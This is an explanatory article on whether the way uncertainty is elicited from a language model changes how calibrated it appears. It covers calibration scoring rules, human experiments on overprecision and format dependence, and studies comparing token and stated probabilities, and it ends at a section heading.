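# Does the Way Uncertainty Is Elicited Change How Calibrated a Language Model Appears?

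## Four ways to ask a model how sure it is, and how the answers are scored

A language model is a program that continues text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every token that might come next. Some of its answers to questions are wrong, so it is useful to have a measure of how likely an answer is to be right, which researchers call the model's confidence. A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence are true. It is overconfident when its average confidence is higher than its average accuracy.

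Researchers can read a model's confidence from its token probabilities, ask for it as a percentage, have the model choose between options, or ask for a range of numbers. The same model can look well calibrated by one method and badly overconfident by another, much as people do when psychologists vary the question. Putting a single belief through all four formats shows why this is puzzling.

### One belief in four formats

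Suppose few texts mention the height of a certain minor lighthouse, and a model's information about it amounts to a normal distribution with a mean of 100 feet and a standard deviation of 10 feet. "Belief" here means only that distribution.

The most direct question is "What is the probability, from 0 to 1, that the lighthouse is lower than 105 feet?" A height of 105 feet is half a standard deviation above the mean, and 69% of a normal distribution lies below that point, so the honest reply is 0.69. This is a stated probability, which researchers call "verbalized confidence". More often, the model gives its own answer and then rates it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) ask a model for a short answer and a number from 0 to 1 for the chance that this answer is right, each on a separate labelled line.

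For choice confidence, the questioner supplies the possible answers: "Is the lighthouse (A) under 105 feet or (B) 105 feet or more? Choose one, and give the probability that each is correct." An honest model picks A and gives it 69%. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) ask true-or-false and multiple-choice questions in roughly this way and take the probability of the preferred option as the model's confidence. If a model's probabilities do not add up to 1, the researchers divide each by the total, so 0.9 for A and 0.4 for B becomes 0.69 for A. With two options, confidence cannot fall below 50% because the preferred option is the one the model rates more likely.

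In interval production, the questioner fixes the probability and the model supplies the bounds of a numeric interval: "Give a lower and an upper bound such that the height lies between them with 90% probability." The middle 90% of a normal distribution lies within 1.645 standard deviations of the mean, so the model should answer about 84 to 116. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) give models a thousand questions of this type, about quantities such as the annual silver deficit of 2025. In interval evaluation, the questioner fixes the bounds and the model supplies the probability. When asked "How likely is it that the height is within 10 feet of 100?", the model should answer 68%. Michael and colleagues use a variant in which the model guesses the age at which a person of a given sex and minimum age will die, then gives the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20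 years of the actual age.

All these numbers come from one curve, and we can also work back from a number to part of the curve. A 90% interval with equal tails leaves a 5% probability above its upper end, whatever the shape of the curve. A model that gives 95 to 105 as its 90% interval therefore implies a 95% probability for "below 105". If it gives 69% when asked directly, it contradicts itself. A coherent model's answers would agree across formats, so a disagreement needs an explanation.

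Arithmetic can be part of the explanation. Suppose that over many such questions the true values have a standard deviation of 20 around the model's mean, twice what the model assumes. Its 90% intervals then contain the true value only 59% of the time, a shortfall of 31 points. It gives "below 105" a probability of 69%, but that turns out to be right 60% of the time, a shortfall of 9 points. The model reports the same belief coherently in both formats, but the shortfall is more than three times as large for the intervals. A difference in the size of the error therefore doesn't prove incoherence. It is harder to explain overconfidence in one format alongside underconfidence in another, or two reports that contradict each other about the same lighthouse.

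### What a token probability measures

The remaining format does not rely on anything the model reports about itself. The questioner writes "Is the lighthouse above or below 105 feet? Answer with one word." The researcher then looks past the word to the probability that the network gave it. For every token $v$ in its vocabulary the network computes a score $z_v$, and

$$p(v \mid \text{text so far}) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}.$$

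When an answer has several tokens, Kim and Kang take the geometric mean of the token probabilities so that long answers are not at a disadvantage. When a vendor hides the probabilities, researchers can ask the same question many times and use how often an answer comes back to estimate the model's probability for that answer.

Nothing in the way models learn ensures the 69% one would naturally expect for "below". A model's initial training minimises the logarithmic loss, the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to each token that came next in the training text. Aboulalaâ (2026) points out in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that the true frequencies minimise this loss, so training pushes towards calibration. But that calibration concerns which token comes next, not whether an assertion is true, so a false statement that many people write is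 a likely continuation.

*Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) extends the argument with a coin biased toward heads. Someone completing a sentence about the coin will say "heads" as often as similar texts do. Someone trying to predict the toss correctly should say "heads" every time, and someone asked for the coin's bias should give a number. These tasks produce three distributions over the same words, and only the last is about the coin. In the lighthouse example, a model that always answers "below" is right 69% of the time, while one that answers "below" 69% of the time and "above" otherwise is right only 0.69² + 0.31², or 57%, of the time. A model that always gives its best answer will therefore put nearly 100% probability on "below" while believing it is only 69% likely.

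Later training can bring a model to that point in one step. Developers commonly reward good responses while penalising departures from the earlier model. Aboulalaâ gives the solution, in which the new probability of a response is proportional to the old one multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. Suppose the earlier model puts 69% on "below", a correct answer earns one point, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The expected rewards are 0.69 for "below" and 0.31 for the other answer, so the odds on "below" rise by a factor of $e^{3.8}$, about 45, and its probability rises to 99%, even though the evidence about the lighthouse has not changed.

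Coin flips show the gap without requiring a guess about what the model believes, because the correct probability is known. In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-Chat to flip a coin, five times with the word "fair" in the prompt and five times without. Both models answered "heads" every time. The average token probability was 1.0 without the word and above 0.99 with it. For a die roll, GPT-4.1 gave "4" a probability of 0.96, when the correct value is one sixth. Toney-Wails and Wails treat the mismatch as a failure, which it is for a user who wants a random draw. Wagner and Abend would call it a category error to read the coin's token probability as the model's confidence that a fair coin lands heads. These judgements are compatible because they concern different uses of the number.

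Free text adds a further complication, which works the other way. If the questioner asks how tall the lighthouse is, the model might write "100 feet", "about 100 ft" or "30 metres", and each wording takes a share of the probability. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gave the effect its name, with "computer" and "PC" as its example. If a model gives 90% to that height but spreads it evenly over three wordings, a researcher who scores one of them will measure only 30%. The obvious fix is to add up the probabilities of the synonyms. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) calls this the additive bridge principle and argues that it is still not obvious that a model's degree of belief can be inferred from its output probabilities. The sum still measures how likely the model is to say something to that effect. It is also not always clear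 which wordings to add. Wagner and Abend, for example, ask where the string "probably heads" belongs.

A stated probability avoids this problem. It also consists of tokens, and the model may put nearly 100% on the string "0.69", but that does no harm. When the question is about a probability, the most accurate reply is the probability the model believes, so even a model that only ever gives its best answer can report 69%. Wagner and Abend favor asking for a stated probability because of what the number means, but they concede that the numbers models actually write are often poorly calibrated. A token probability may still track correctness in practice, though it shifts with the text placed before the answer. Finding out which of the two is closer to the truth requires scoring both.

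### Scoring probabilities

Let $c_i$ be the confidence attached to answer $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Perfect calibration means that $P(y=1 \mid c=q)=q$ for every $q$. Overconfidence is the mean of $c_i$ minus the mean of $y_i$. Since positive and negative gaps can cancel in that difference, most studies also report the expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort the $n$ answers into bins of similar confidence, usually ten of equal width, and compute

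$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\bigr|,$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$. The Brier score dispenses with bins and averages the squared error,

$$\text{Brier}=\frac1n\sum_i (c_i-y_i)^2.$$

For both, lower is better. AUROC concerns order alone. It is the chance that a right answer, drawn at random, has higher confidence than a wrong one, with ties counting half:

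$$\text{AUROC}=P(c_{\text{right}}>c_{\text{wrong}})+\tfrac12P(c_{\text{right}}=c_{\text{wrong}}).$$

Here 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

Ten answers can show how these differ. Four of the first five are right, and two of the last five. The table gives scores for three ways of assigning confidence to all ten answers.

| Confidence on the first five and the last five | Overconfidence | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
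|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| 80% and 40% | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 60% and 60% | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

The ECE in the top row is half of the 10-point gap plus half of the 20-point gap, or 0.15. Of the 24 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the right one has higher confidence in 12 and the two tie in 10. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 17/24. Lowering the confidences to 80% and 40% removes the calibration error but doesn't change the AUROC, because the order of the answers stays the same. Giving every answer 60% is just as well calibrated, so it has a better ECE than the top row, but its AUROC is worse because a user can't tell from the confidences which answers to trust.

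ECE also depends on how hard the questions are and how strict the marker is. If a stricter marker accepts five of the ten answers instead of six, the ECE of a uniform 60% confidence rises from 0 to 0.10, even though the confidence scores are the same. Kim and Kang therefore recommend that studies report a ranking measure such as AUROC alongside ECE.

The Brier score is strictly proper, and ECE is not. A scoring rule is proper if no report has a better expected score than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) sets out the theory. For the 69% belief discussed earlier, the expected Brier penalty for reporting $r$ is $0.69(1-r)^2+0.31r^2$. This is lowest at the honest report, with a value of 0.214 at $r=0.69$, compared with 0.25 at $r=0.5$ and 0.31 at $r=1$. If the reward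 were instead the probability placed on the true outcome, the expected reward would be $0.31+0.38r$, which is highest at $r=1$, so the forecaster would do best by claiming certainty. Gneiting and Raftery show that this linear score is improper despite its intuitive appeal. Plain accuracy is proper but not strictly proper, because any report above 50% earns the same score. Under ECE, a forecaster who knows which answers are shaky loses nothing by reporting 60% on all ten.

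Two differences in scoring conventions can confuse readers who compare papers. Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as rewards, so higher is better, whereas most of the recent literature minimises them, as *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) observes. Gneiting and Raftery also sum the squared errors over all the options in their Brier score, which doubles the figure in the table for a question with two options.

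### Scoring intervals

For intervals the simplest measure is coverage, the share that contain the true value. With bounds $l_i$ and $u_i$ and true value $x_i$,

$$\text{coverage}=\frac1n\sum_i \mathbf 1\{l_i\le x_i\le u_i\}.$$

A set of 90% intervals should have coverage near 90%. Lower coverage is a sign of overprecision, which is excessive certainty about a quantity. But coverage ignores the width of the intervals. Qin and Andriushchenko point out that a model that always answers "minus infinity to plus infinity" has 100% coverage. A model could even reach exactly 90% dishonestly by giving an infinite interval on nine questions out of ten and an obviously wrong one on the tenth.

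The Winkler interval score, which the statistician Robert Winkler described in 1972, charges for width as well. For an interval at level $1-\alpha$ it is

$$W=(u-l)+\frac{2}{\alpha}(l-x)\,\mathbf 1\{x<l\}+\frac{2}{\alpha}(x-u)\,\mathbf 1\{x>u\},$$

and lower is better. At the 90% level $\alpha$ is 0.1, so each foot by which the interval misses the truth costs as much as 20 feet of width. Suppose the lighthouse turns out to be 120 feet tall. The interval 84 to 116 scores 32 for its width and 80 for missing by 4 feet, 112 in all. The interval 95 to 105 scores 10 plus 300. The cautious 70 to 130 contains the truth and scores 60, which beats both. That is one lighthouse, however. Averaged over the whole belief, with mean 100 and standard deviation 10, the expected scores are about 41 for the honest interval, 89 for the narrow one and 60 for the wide one. *FinBench* (2026), a benchmark for financial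 forecasts that applies the same score to 80% intervals, has names for the two faults: wide intervals are "cowardice" and tight ones that miss are "recklessness".

Methods with nearly identical coverage can have very different Winkler scores, as a simulation by Gneiting and Raftery shows. They used three methods to generate 100,000 forecasts each, with 95% intervals, for a process whose variability changes from step to step. Coverage was 95.0%, 95.1% and 95.0%, but the average Winkler scores, where lower is better, were 9.6, 16.1 and 10.6. The worst method ignored the current state of the process and used one wide interval throughout. The method that scored 10.6 had the narrowest intervals on average, but it did worse than the method that scored 9.6 because its interval shrank to a single point exactly when the outcome was most variable.

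The score is in the units of the quantity, so an average over questions about populations and percentages would reflect almost only the populations. Qin and Andriushchenko therefore take logarithms of the bounds and the true value before scoring. The interval 84 to 116 then has the same width, 0.32, as 840 to 1,160. The score stays proper because logarithms preserve the order of values, but the method works only for positive quantities.

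A request for "a 90% interval" is ambiguous because more than one interval can hold 90% of the belief. In the lighthouse example, "anything below 113 feet" does, and so does "84 to 116 feet". The Winkler score favours the interval that leaves 5% on each side. Brehmer and Gneiting (2020), in *Scoring Interval Forecasts*, prove that honestly reporting this equal-tailed interval minimises the expected score, and that no score does the same for the shortest 90% interval in practically relevant settings. The two intervals coincide when the belief is symmetric, as with the lighthouse, but differ when it is skewed, as in a forecast of deaths in an epidemic. In the skewed case, a model that gives the shortest interval can score worse even if it has judged the probabilities correctly. It is therefore better to ask for the 5th and 95th percentiles when using the Winkler score.

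## Experiments on people: intervals look more overconfident than choices

Before anyone studied the effect in language models, psychologists found that people look more overconfident in some formats than in others. They also found that "overconfidence" covers several different errors. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes three. A student who thinks she got five quiz answers right when she got three shows overestimation. If she thinks she had the best score in the class when half the class beat her, that is overplacement. Intervals that are too narrow are a sign of overprecision.

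People can make one of these errors without the others. Moore and Healy gave 82 students 18 ten-question trivia quizzes and asked them for the probability of each possible score, from 0 to 10, for themselves and for another participant. After easy quizzes, the students underestimated their own scores by 0.22 points on average but overrated themselves relative to others. After hard quizzes, they overestimated their scores by 0.79 points but underrated themselves relative to others. But they were overprecise at every level of difficulty. From each set of probabilities, Moore and Healy took the range of scores closest to a 90% interval. The students assigned these ranges an average probability of 90.5%, but the ranges contained the actual score only 73.1% of the time.

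Questions with two options cannot separate overestimation from overprecision. Someone who is too sure that absinthe is a liqueur and not a precious stone (overprecision) is also too sure of having answered correctly (overestimation). As with estimates of their own scores, people are therefore overconfident in their choices on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. A researcher could make choices look better or worse calibrated than intervals by picking the questions. A fair comparison needs questions drawn at random from some natural set, such as the populations of all countries.

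### The same quantities in different formats

Juslin, Wennerholm and Olsson coined the term "format dependence" in 1999. They compared intervals with judgments about one side of a threshold, such as "What is the probability that Burma has more than 75 million inhabitants?" *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration* (Hansson, Juslin and Winman, 2003) summarises the pattern found in this research. When people choose between two answers and rate their confidence in the choice from 50% to 100%, their average bias is close to zero. When they rate a single statement from 0% to 100%, they are slightly overconfident. When they produce intervals, they are extremely overconfident. Intervals that people call 100% certain often contain the true value only about 40% of the time.

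Part of the overconfidence that earlier studies reported for choices may be a statistical artefact. If a person's confidence is right on average but varies at random from one question to the next, their most confident answers will include many for which the random error was upward. Those answers will look overconfident even though the person has no general bias. Klayman, Soll and colleagues (1999), in *Overconfidence*, ran three experiments with methods that separate such effects from systematic bias. They found little general overconfidence in choices between two answers, but the same participants' 90% intervals contained the true answer about half the time or less.

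In 2004, Soll and Klayman asked for the same 80% interval in two ways, both of which leave a 10% chance that the true value falls below the interval and a 10% chance that it falls above. When people gave both ends at once, the intervals contained the true value 39% of the time. When they separately gave a number they were 90% sure the true value was above and a number they were 90% sure it was below, coverage rose to 57%.

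Hansson and colleagues tested how people judge an interval that already exists, which the studies above did not do. They point out that the older studies compared judgments about one side of a threshold with intervals that have two ends, so the difference in overconfidence might come from the number of ends. They had twenty Swedish students produce intervals for the populations of randomly drawn countries, 120 intervals each, at the 50%, 75% and 100% levels. Twenty other students saw the same intervals without the levels and gave the probability that each contained the true population. These evaluators were overconfident by about 10 percentage points. The test statistic implies that the producers were overconfident by roughly 16 points more. When the evaluators later produced their own intervals, they were about as overconfident as the first group.

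In two experiments published in 2004, Winman, Hansson and Juslin found that the bias almost vanished when people evaluated intervals instead of producing them. *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment* (Haran, Moore and Morewedge, 2010) describes a procedure they built on this result. The computer shows an interval, and the person says how likely it is to contain the answer. If the target is 90% and the person says 95%, the next interval is narrower. If the person says 70%, it is wider. This continues until the person's judgment matches the target. The final intervals were less overprecise than those people produced directly, but the improvement did not last when people went back to producing intervals unaided. Haran is less impressed by evaluation than Winman and colleagues were, and describes the gains from such methods as modest in the dissertation *Subjective Probability Interval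 Estimates*.

### Spreading probability over every possibility

If people judge a given interval better than they produce one, a researcher can divide the whole range of values into bands and ask for the probability of each. Haran and colleagues call this method SPIES (Subjective Probability Interval Estimates). In their first experiment, 103 residents of Pittsburgh forecast the city's high temperature one month ahead. Each gave a 90% interval, gave the 5th and 95th percentiles separately, and divided 100% among nine bands running from "below 40°F" to "110°F or above". To get a 90% interval from the bands, the researchers started with the most likely band and added neighbouring bands until the total reached 90%, counting only part of the last one. The intervals that people produced contained the actual temperature 74% of the time, as did the pairs of percentiles. The intervals from the bands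 contained it 88% of the time.

A second experiment, in which 116 people forecast the temperature in Washington, found a much larger difference, with 29% for produced intervals and 74% for bands. But these percentages are shares of people, not of questions, and the people in each study were forecasting nearly the same weather. The actual temperatures all fell between 67°F and 73°F in Pittsburgh and between 31°F and 40°F in Washington. A single warm week could have changed either figure substantially, which may be why the same request for a 90% interval gave 74% in Pittsburgh and 29% in Washington.

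The third experiment does not have this weakness. Haran and colleagues asked 334 people for the years in which sixteen twentieth-century US presidents first won election. Participants knew that every answer lay between 1900 and 1999, and the answers were spread over the whole century. The intervals people produced themselves contained the right year 54% of the time. Intervals from ten one-decade bands contained it 77% of the time, still 13 points short of 90%. The bands gave intervals twice as wide, 36 years against 18, but the midpoints were no closer to the truth, so the method made people less precise without making them better informed.

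The width of people's answers partly depends on how the researcher draws the bands, so the bands may not simply reveal a belief that the interval question hides. In the Washington experiment, some participants saw the temperature scale in ten bands and others saw the same scale in twenty. If participants were reporting a fixed belief, halving the width of the bands should have roughly doubled the number to which they gave any probability. That number rose only from 4.2 to 6.4, so finer bands produced narrower intervals. People seem to spread probability over a number of bands they find comfortable.

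Still, using bands also affected the intervals people gave later. In the election study, people who had first answered questions about eight presidents using bands later gave intervals averaging 20.8 years wide, compared with 15.6 years for people who started with intervals. Haran's later experiments found a similar carry-over between questions with no content in common, but only in some conditions. In one experiment, participants studied a set of values before estimating, and practice with bands helped only when they had a moderate amount of time to study.

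*Elicitations of Confidence*, a Berkeley dissertation, compares choosing an answer and then rating confidence in it with spreading 100% over all the answers at once. Across seven studies, people who spread the 100% had higher average confidence in their favourite answer, especially on hard questions. In three of the four preregistered studies, the difference came from people who chose an answer and then gave it less than 50%, which is incoherent when there are only two answers because the other one would be the better choice. Without these responses, the difference disappeared. Requiring probabilities to add up can therefore raise confidence in a choice by removing incoherent reports, while bands lower confidence in a narrow interval.

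### Errors that people do not allow for

The lighthouse example suggests the simplest explanation of format dependence: people report one coherent belief in every format, but the belief is too narrow. Take a normal belief with standard deviation $\sigma$. Suppose its centre is off by an extra error, also normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, for which the person makes no allowance. The truth then varies around the centre with variance $\sigma^2+\sigma^2=2\sigma^2$. A 90% interval extends $1.645\sigma$ to each side, so

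$$\text{coverage}=2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{1.645}{\sqrt2}\right)-1=2\,\Phi(1.163)-1\approx0.76,$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $x$. For a choice, let the threshold lie one $\sigma$ from the centre. The person gives the likelier side $\Phi(1)$, or 84%, and is right with probability $\Phi(1/\sqrt2)$, or 76%. The shortfall is 14 points for the interval and 8 for the choice.

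This explains only part of the human results. For 90% intervals to contain the truth just 50% of the time, the truth would have to vary 2.44 times as widely as the person believes, because $1.645/2.44$ is 0.674 and half of a normal distribution lies within 0.674 standard deviations of its mean. A choice made with 84% confidence would then be right $\Phi(1/2.44)$, or 66%, of the time, and one made with 69% confidence would be right 58% of the time. These shortfalls of 18 and 11 points are larger than any Klayman and colleagues found in choices. The shortfall for choices would be small only if most thresholds lay either very close to the centre of the person's belief distribution, where the person claims little more than 50% confidence, or so far into the tails that the person is almost always right.

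The students in the Swedish experiment were judging other people's intervals, so their evaluations are not a decisive objection. A coherent person should assign 90% to their own 90% interval, but can assign less to someone else's. Suppose two people share the same general knowledge and each makes the extra error of size $\sigma$ independently. Their centres then differ with variance $2\sigma^2$. Adding the evaluator's own uncertainty gives $3\sigma^2$, so the evaluator will on average give the other person's 90% interval a probability of $2\Phi(1.645/\sqrt3)-1$, or 66%. That is below the actual coverage of 76%, so the evaluator would look underconfident.

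In a better test, economists asked people for ten 90% intervals and then asked how many of the ten they thought contained the truth. A coherent person would answer nine, but the average answer was about six. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people hold a single narrow belief, which every format measures accurately. The result is not quite conclusive, because "how many of these ten?" is another format, and Moore and Healy note that people tend to be less overconfident about frequencies than about single answers.

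### Small samples from memory

Juslin, Winman and Hansson proposed that people have no fixed belief to report and instead answer by recalling a few similar cases. *The naïve intuitive statistician* (2007) is the main statement of this naive sampling model. People are "naive" in it because they describe their sample accurately but treat it as if it were the whole population. Asked how likely it is that Burma has between 25 and 60 million inhabitants, a person might recall the populations of four other Asian countries. If one of the four falls in that range, the person gives the interval a probability of 25%. If asked to produce an interval instead, the person takes its ends from the spread of the same four numbers.

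A share is safe to treat in this way and a spread is not. On average, the share of a random sample that falls inside a given interval equals the share of the population that does. The range of a small sample, however, is nearly always narrower than the range of the population. Let someone recall $n$ cases and take the lowest and highest as the ends of an interval that is sure to hold the new case. If the new case comes from the same population, it is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places when all the cases stand in order of size. It falls outside the range only if it is the lowest or the highest, so

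$$P(\text{inside})=1-\frac{2}{n+1}=\frac{n-1}{n+1}.$$

The coverage is 50% with three cases, 60% with four and 67% with five, and it would take nineteen to reach 90%. A careful person who wants a 90% interval from four cases will move the ends in a little. For a quantity spread evenly over its range, that lowers the coverage to $0.9\times0.6$, or 54%, which is close to what Klayman and colleagues found.

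Hansson and colleagues checked this reasoning by simulating two million judgments about the populations of the 188 countries in a United Nations database. Each judgment was based on a sample of recalled countries from the same continent. With samples of three, only half of the true populations fell inside the "100%" intervals. Probabilities estimated for the same intervals from a fresh sample were close to the actual coverage. The simulation also separates two sources of error. Small samples understate the spread, so with four cases and a normal distribution, a 50% interval would hold 39% of new values even if the sample's centre were in the right place. The centre is usually a little off as well, which lowers the figure to 34%.

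The theory still predicts some overconfidence in choices. Suppose a person recalls four cases, and the threshold in the question comes at random from the same population. The person picks whichever side has more of the recalled cases and uses their share as the confidence. The number of cases above the threshold is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, so the average confidence is $(100+75+50+75+100)/5$, or 80%. The choice is right five times in six when the cases split four to zero, four times in six when they split three to one, and half the time when they split evenly, so average accuracy is 70%. Choices are therefore overconfident by 10 percentage points and 90% intervals by 36. This ordering matches the experiments, though the near-zero bias they found for choices is lower than this simple version predicts.

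The theory predicts that if short-term memory limits the sample, more knowledge should do little to improve the calibration of intervals. In *Probability Intervals and Sample Constraints* (2004), Hansson and colleagues taught 26 people the fictitious incomes of 136 companies. Half the people went through the list twice and half went through it four times. The group with more training gave more correct point estimates, but their intervals were no better calibrated. The theory fitted both groups' results best when it assumed a sample of five cases. Hansson and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that the theory did not predict a difference in width between the two groups' intervals.

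Later work supports the idea that people draw the sample from memory when they are asked the question. In four experiments by Lindskog, Winman and Juslin (2013), participants sometimes guessed values that their answers to further questions showed they knew to be the least probable. This could easily happen if they recalled only a handful of cases and those cases were unrepresentative, but it would be odd if they consulted a stored summary of the whole distribution. Hansson's thesis, *A naïve sampling model of intuitive confidence intervals*, also reports that older people are more overconfident than younger people when they give intervals, but not when they judge probabilities.

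The theory has more trouble explaining Soll and Klayman's result, in which coverage rose from 39% to 57% when people gave each end of the interval separately. Searching memory once for each end would explain this rise only if people also recalled more cases for each end, or did something other than read the ends off the sample. The chance that a new value falls inside an interval is the chance that it lies below the upper end minus the chance that it lies below the lower end. That difference is the same whether the two ends come from one sample or from two samples of the same size, as long as the ends do not cross.

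### Answers meant to be useful

Yaniv and Foster suggested in 1995 that people trade accuracy for informativeness. If a friend asks when your train arrives, "about six" is a better answer than "between four and nine", even though it is more likely to be wrong. People asked for an interval have a reason to make the same trade, since a narrower interval rules out more possibilities, but people asked for a probability do not, because "95%" rules out no more than "60%". On this account, people's uncertainty may be well calibrated, but when asked for a 90% interval they give a guess about as precise as they would in everyday conversation.

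This explains why people expect only six of their ten "90%" intervals to be right. It also explains why asking for each end of an interval separately helps, because a lower bound of 50 million is just as definite an answer as one of 60 million. In some experiments, people gave intervals of much the same width whether the researcher asked for 75% or 99% certainty, as one would expect if they paid little attention to the number. When economists asked about frequencies and paid for good answers, measured overconfidence in intervals fell by about 65%.

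Critics reply that an experiment's instructions differ from an everyday question. Someone who understands "90%", and earns money by meeting it, has no reason to give a 60% interval for the sake of conversation. Defenders answer that most experiments have offered no such reward, and that people could game a reward for coverage alone. The Winkler score would be a fair way to pay them, but a small payment in a laboratory may not be enough to make people drop a habit that serves them well in everyday life.

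Moore and Healy's quiz results are harder for the account to explain. Their students assigned probabilities to all eleven possible scores instead of giving an interval, so they had nothing to gain from a narrow one. They were paid under a quadratic rule that rewards honest probabilities. Yet the 90% ranges derived from these probabilities contained only 73% of the scores. The share was lowest, at 55%, before the students had seen the quiz, and rose to 86% when they had taken it but not yet learned the answers. Some overprecision therefore remains when usefulness cannot be the motive, at least where people know little.

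There is also evidence that people attend to the confidence level. The Swedish students gave clearly wider intervals at 100% than at 50%. In Pittsburgh, percentiles given separately were about 10 degrees further apart than the ends of ordinary intervals, as the informativeness account would predict, but they contained the actual temperature no more often. The desire to be useful probably explains much of the gap between produced intervals and other formats. It does not explain all the overprecision that Moore and Healy measured, and small samples may account for some of the rest.

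### What a language model would have to do

To repeat the human result, a language model would need to give 90% intervals that contain the true value about half the time, and make choices about the same randomly drawn quantities that are biased by no more than a few points. Low coverage alone would show overprecision, but not that it depends on the question format. The table shows what each explanation predicts, assuming an unrecognised error large enough to produce 50% coverage and a memory sample of four cases.

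| Test | Unrecognised error | Sample of four | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of 90% intervals | 50% | 54% | Below 90%, no fixed figure |
| Choices between two sides of a threshold | Held at 84%, right 66% | Held at 80%, right 70% | Little bias |
| Probability given to its own 90% interval | 90% | About 54% with a fresh sample | Close to actual coverage |
| Coverage with separate percentiles | No change | No change | Higher |

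A researcher can test self-evaluation more cleanly in a language model than in people. The model is shown its own interval in a new conversation, without the original confidence level or any sign of where the interval came from, and asked how likely the interval is to contain the true value. If it gives the 90% originally requested, its belief is coherent but too narrow. If it gives something near the interval's actual coverage, the request to produce an interval caused the overconfidence. In the same conversation, the earlier answer could anchor the later one. The naive sampling model would also predict a smaller gap between the two answers in that case, because it attributes the gap to drawing a fresh sample for the second answer, and people who drew the same sample twice would show no gap.

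The sampling account also allows a test that can be run more exactly on a model than on people. The researcher asks the model to list $n$ comparable cases and then give an interval that is certain to contain the answer. If the model takes the lowest and highest values on its list as the ends of the interval, and the listed cases are a fair sample, coverage should be 50% after three cases, 60% after four and 90% after nineteen. A model that also uses its other knowledge should exceed these figures when the list is short.

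Using bands should also raise coverage, by 15 to 45 percentage points if the model behaves like Haran's participants. Splitting each band in two should make the intervals narrower, and a model that has just filled in bands should give intervals about a third wider in its next few answers. For multiple-choice questions, spreading 100% over the options should raise confidence in the favourite compared with choosing an answer and then rating it, but only if the model sometimes picks one of two answers and then gives it less than 50%.

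## Token probabilities against stated probabilities on the same answers

In 2023 and 2024, three research groups compared the probabilities that language models state with other estimates of the models' confidence, and each favoured a different method.

In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) found that stated probabilities were usually better calibrated than token probabilities. Training on human ratings had worsened the token calibration of Meta's Llama 2, and they wanted to know whether stated probabilities were affected too. They tested ChatGPT, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Llama 2 on trivia questions (TriviaQA), science questions (SciQ) and questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). Most vendors hid the token probabilities, so the researchers sampled ten answers, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the largest group's share as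 an estimate. In a separate prompt, they asked the model for its best guess and the probability that it was correct. On TriviaQA, GPT-4's ECE was 0.078 for the sampled probabilities and 0.024 for the stated ones. On SciQ, the difference was smaller, 0.219 against 0.201, but asking for four guesses with a probability for each reduced the stated error to 0.056. Claude 1's stated probabilities for single guesses on SciQ, however, had a larger error than its sampled ones.

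In *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024) found that token probabilities matched the correctness of answers better than stated certainty did for all four models they tested. They gave Llama 2, Mistral and two versions of GPT-3.5 questions that people had typed into Google, and told the models to add "certain" or "uncertain" after a short answer. They also averaged the log probabilities of the answer's tokens and counted the answer as certain if the average passed a threshold. They scored each method by the share of answers that were either right and certain or wrong and uncertain. For ChatGPT, stated certainty scored 52.5% and token probabilities scored 67.4%.

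Much of that lead comes from the threshold. The researchers chose it to maximise the score on a fifth of the questions, but they made no similar adjustment to the models' words. ChatGPT answered 42.3% of the questions correctly, so labelling every answer uncertain would score 57.7% and beat ChatGPT's own words. For Llama 2, the same labelling would score 70.4%, and the tuned token threshold scored only 72.5%. Ni and colleagues also found that, without any threshold, token probabilities generally correlated more strongly with correctness than the words did. This is better evidence for token probabilities, but it is limited because a choice between two words can't rank answers very finely.

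Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, had GPT-3.5 reason step by step, answer, and state its confidence. They compared the confidence stated in a single reply with the level of agreement among five replies. Agreement did better on both measures, with an average AUROC of 0.73 and ECE of 0.19 over five datasets, compared with 0.56 and 0.25 for stated confidence.

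The two studies largely agree outside arithmetic when the prompt asks for several guesses, although this result seems to contradict Tian and colleagues, whose sampled probability is nearly the same quantity as agreement among samples. A little under half of the gain in AUROC from using agreement came from one of the five datasets, a set of arithmetic problems, where agreement raised AUROC from 0.55 to 0.93. Xiong and colleagues also tried a prompt that asks for several guesses, as Tian and colleagues had. On the other four datasets, the stated probabilities from that prompt averaged an AUROC of 0.67, against 0.68 for agreement, and had a lower ECE, 0.17 against 0.22.

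How calibrated a model appears also depends on the measure. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 solved 93.6% of the arithmetic problems and stated 100% confidence in every answer. Its ECE was an excellent 0.064, but a user couldn't use the confidences to find the wrong answers because they were all the same.

### The same answer after different text

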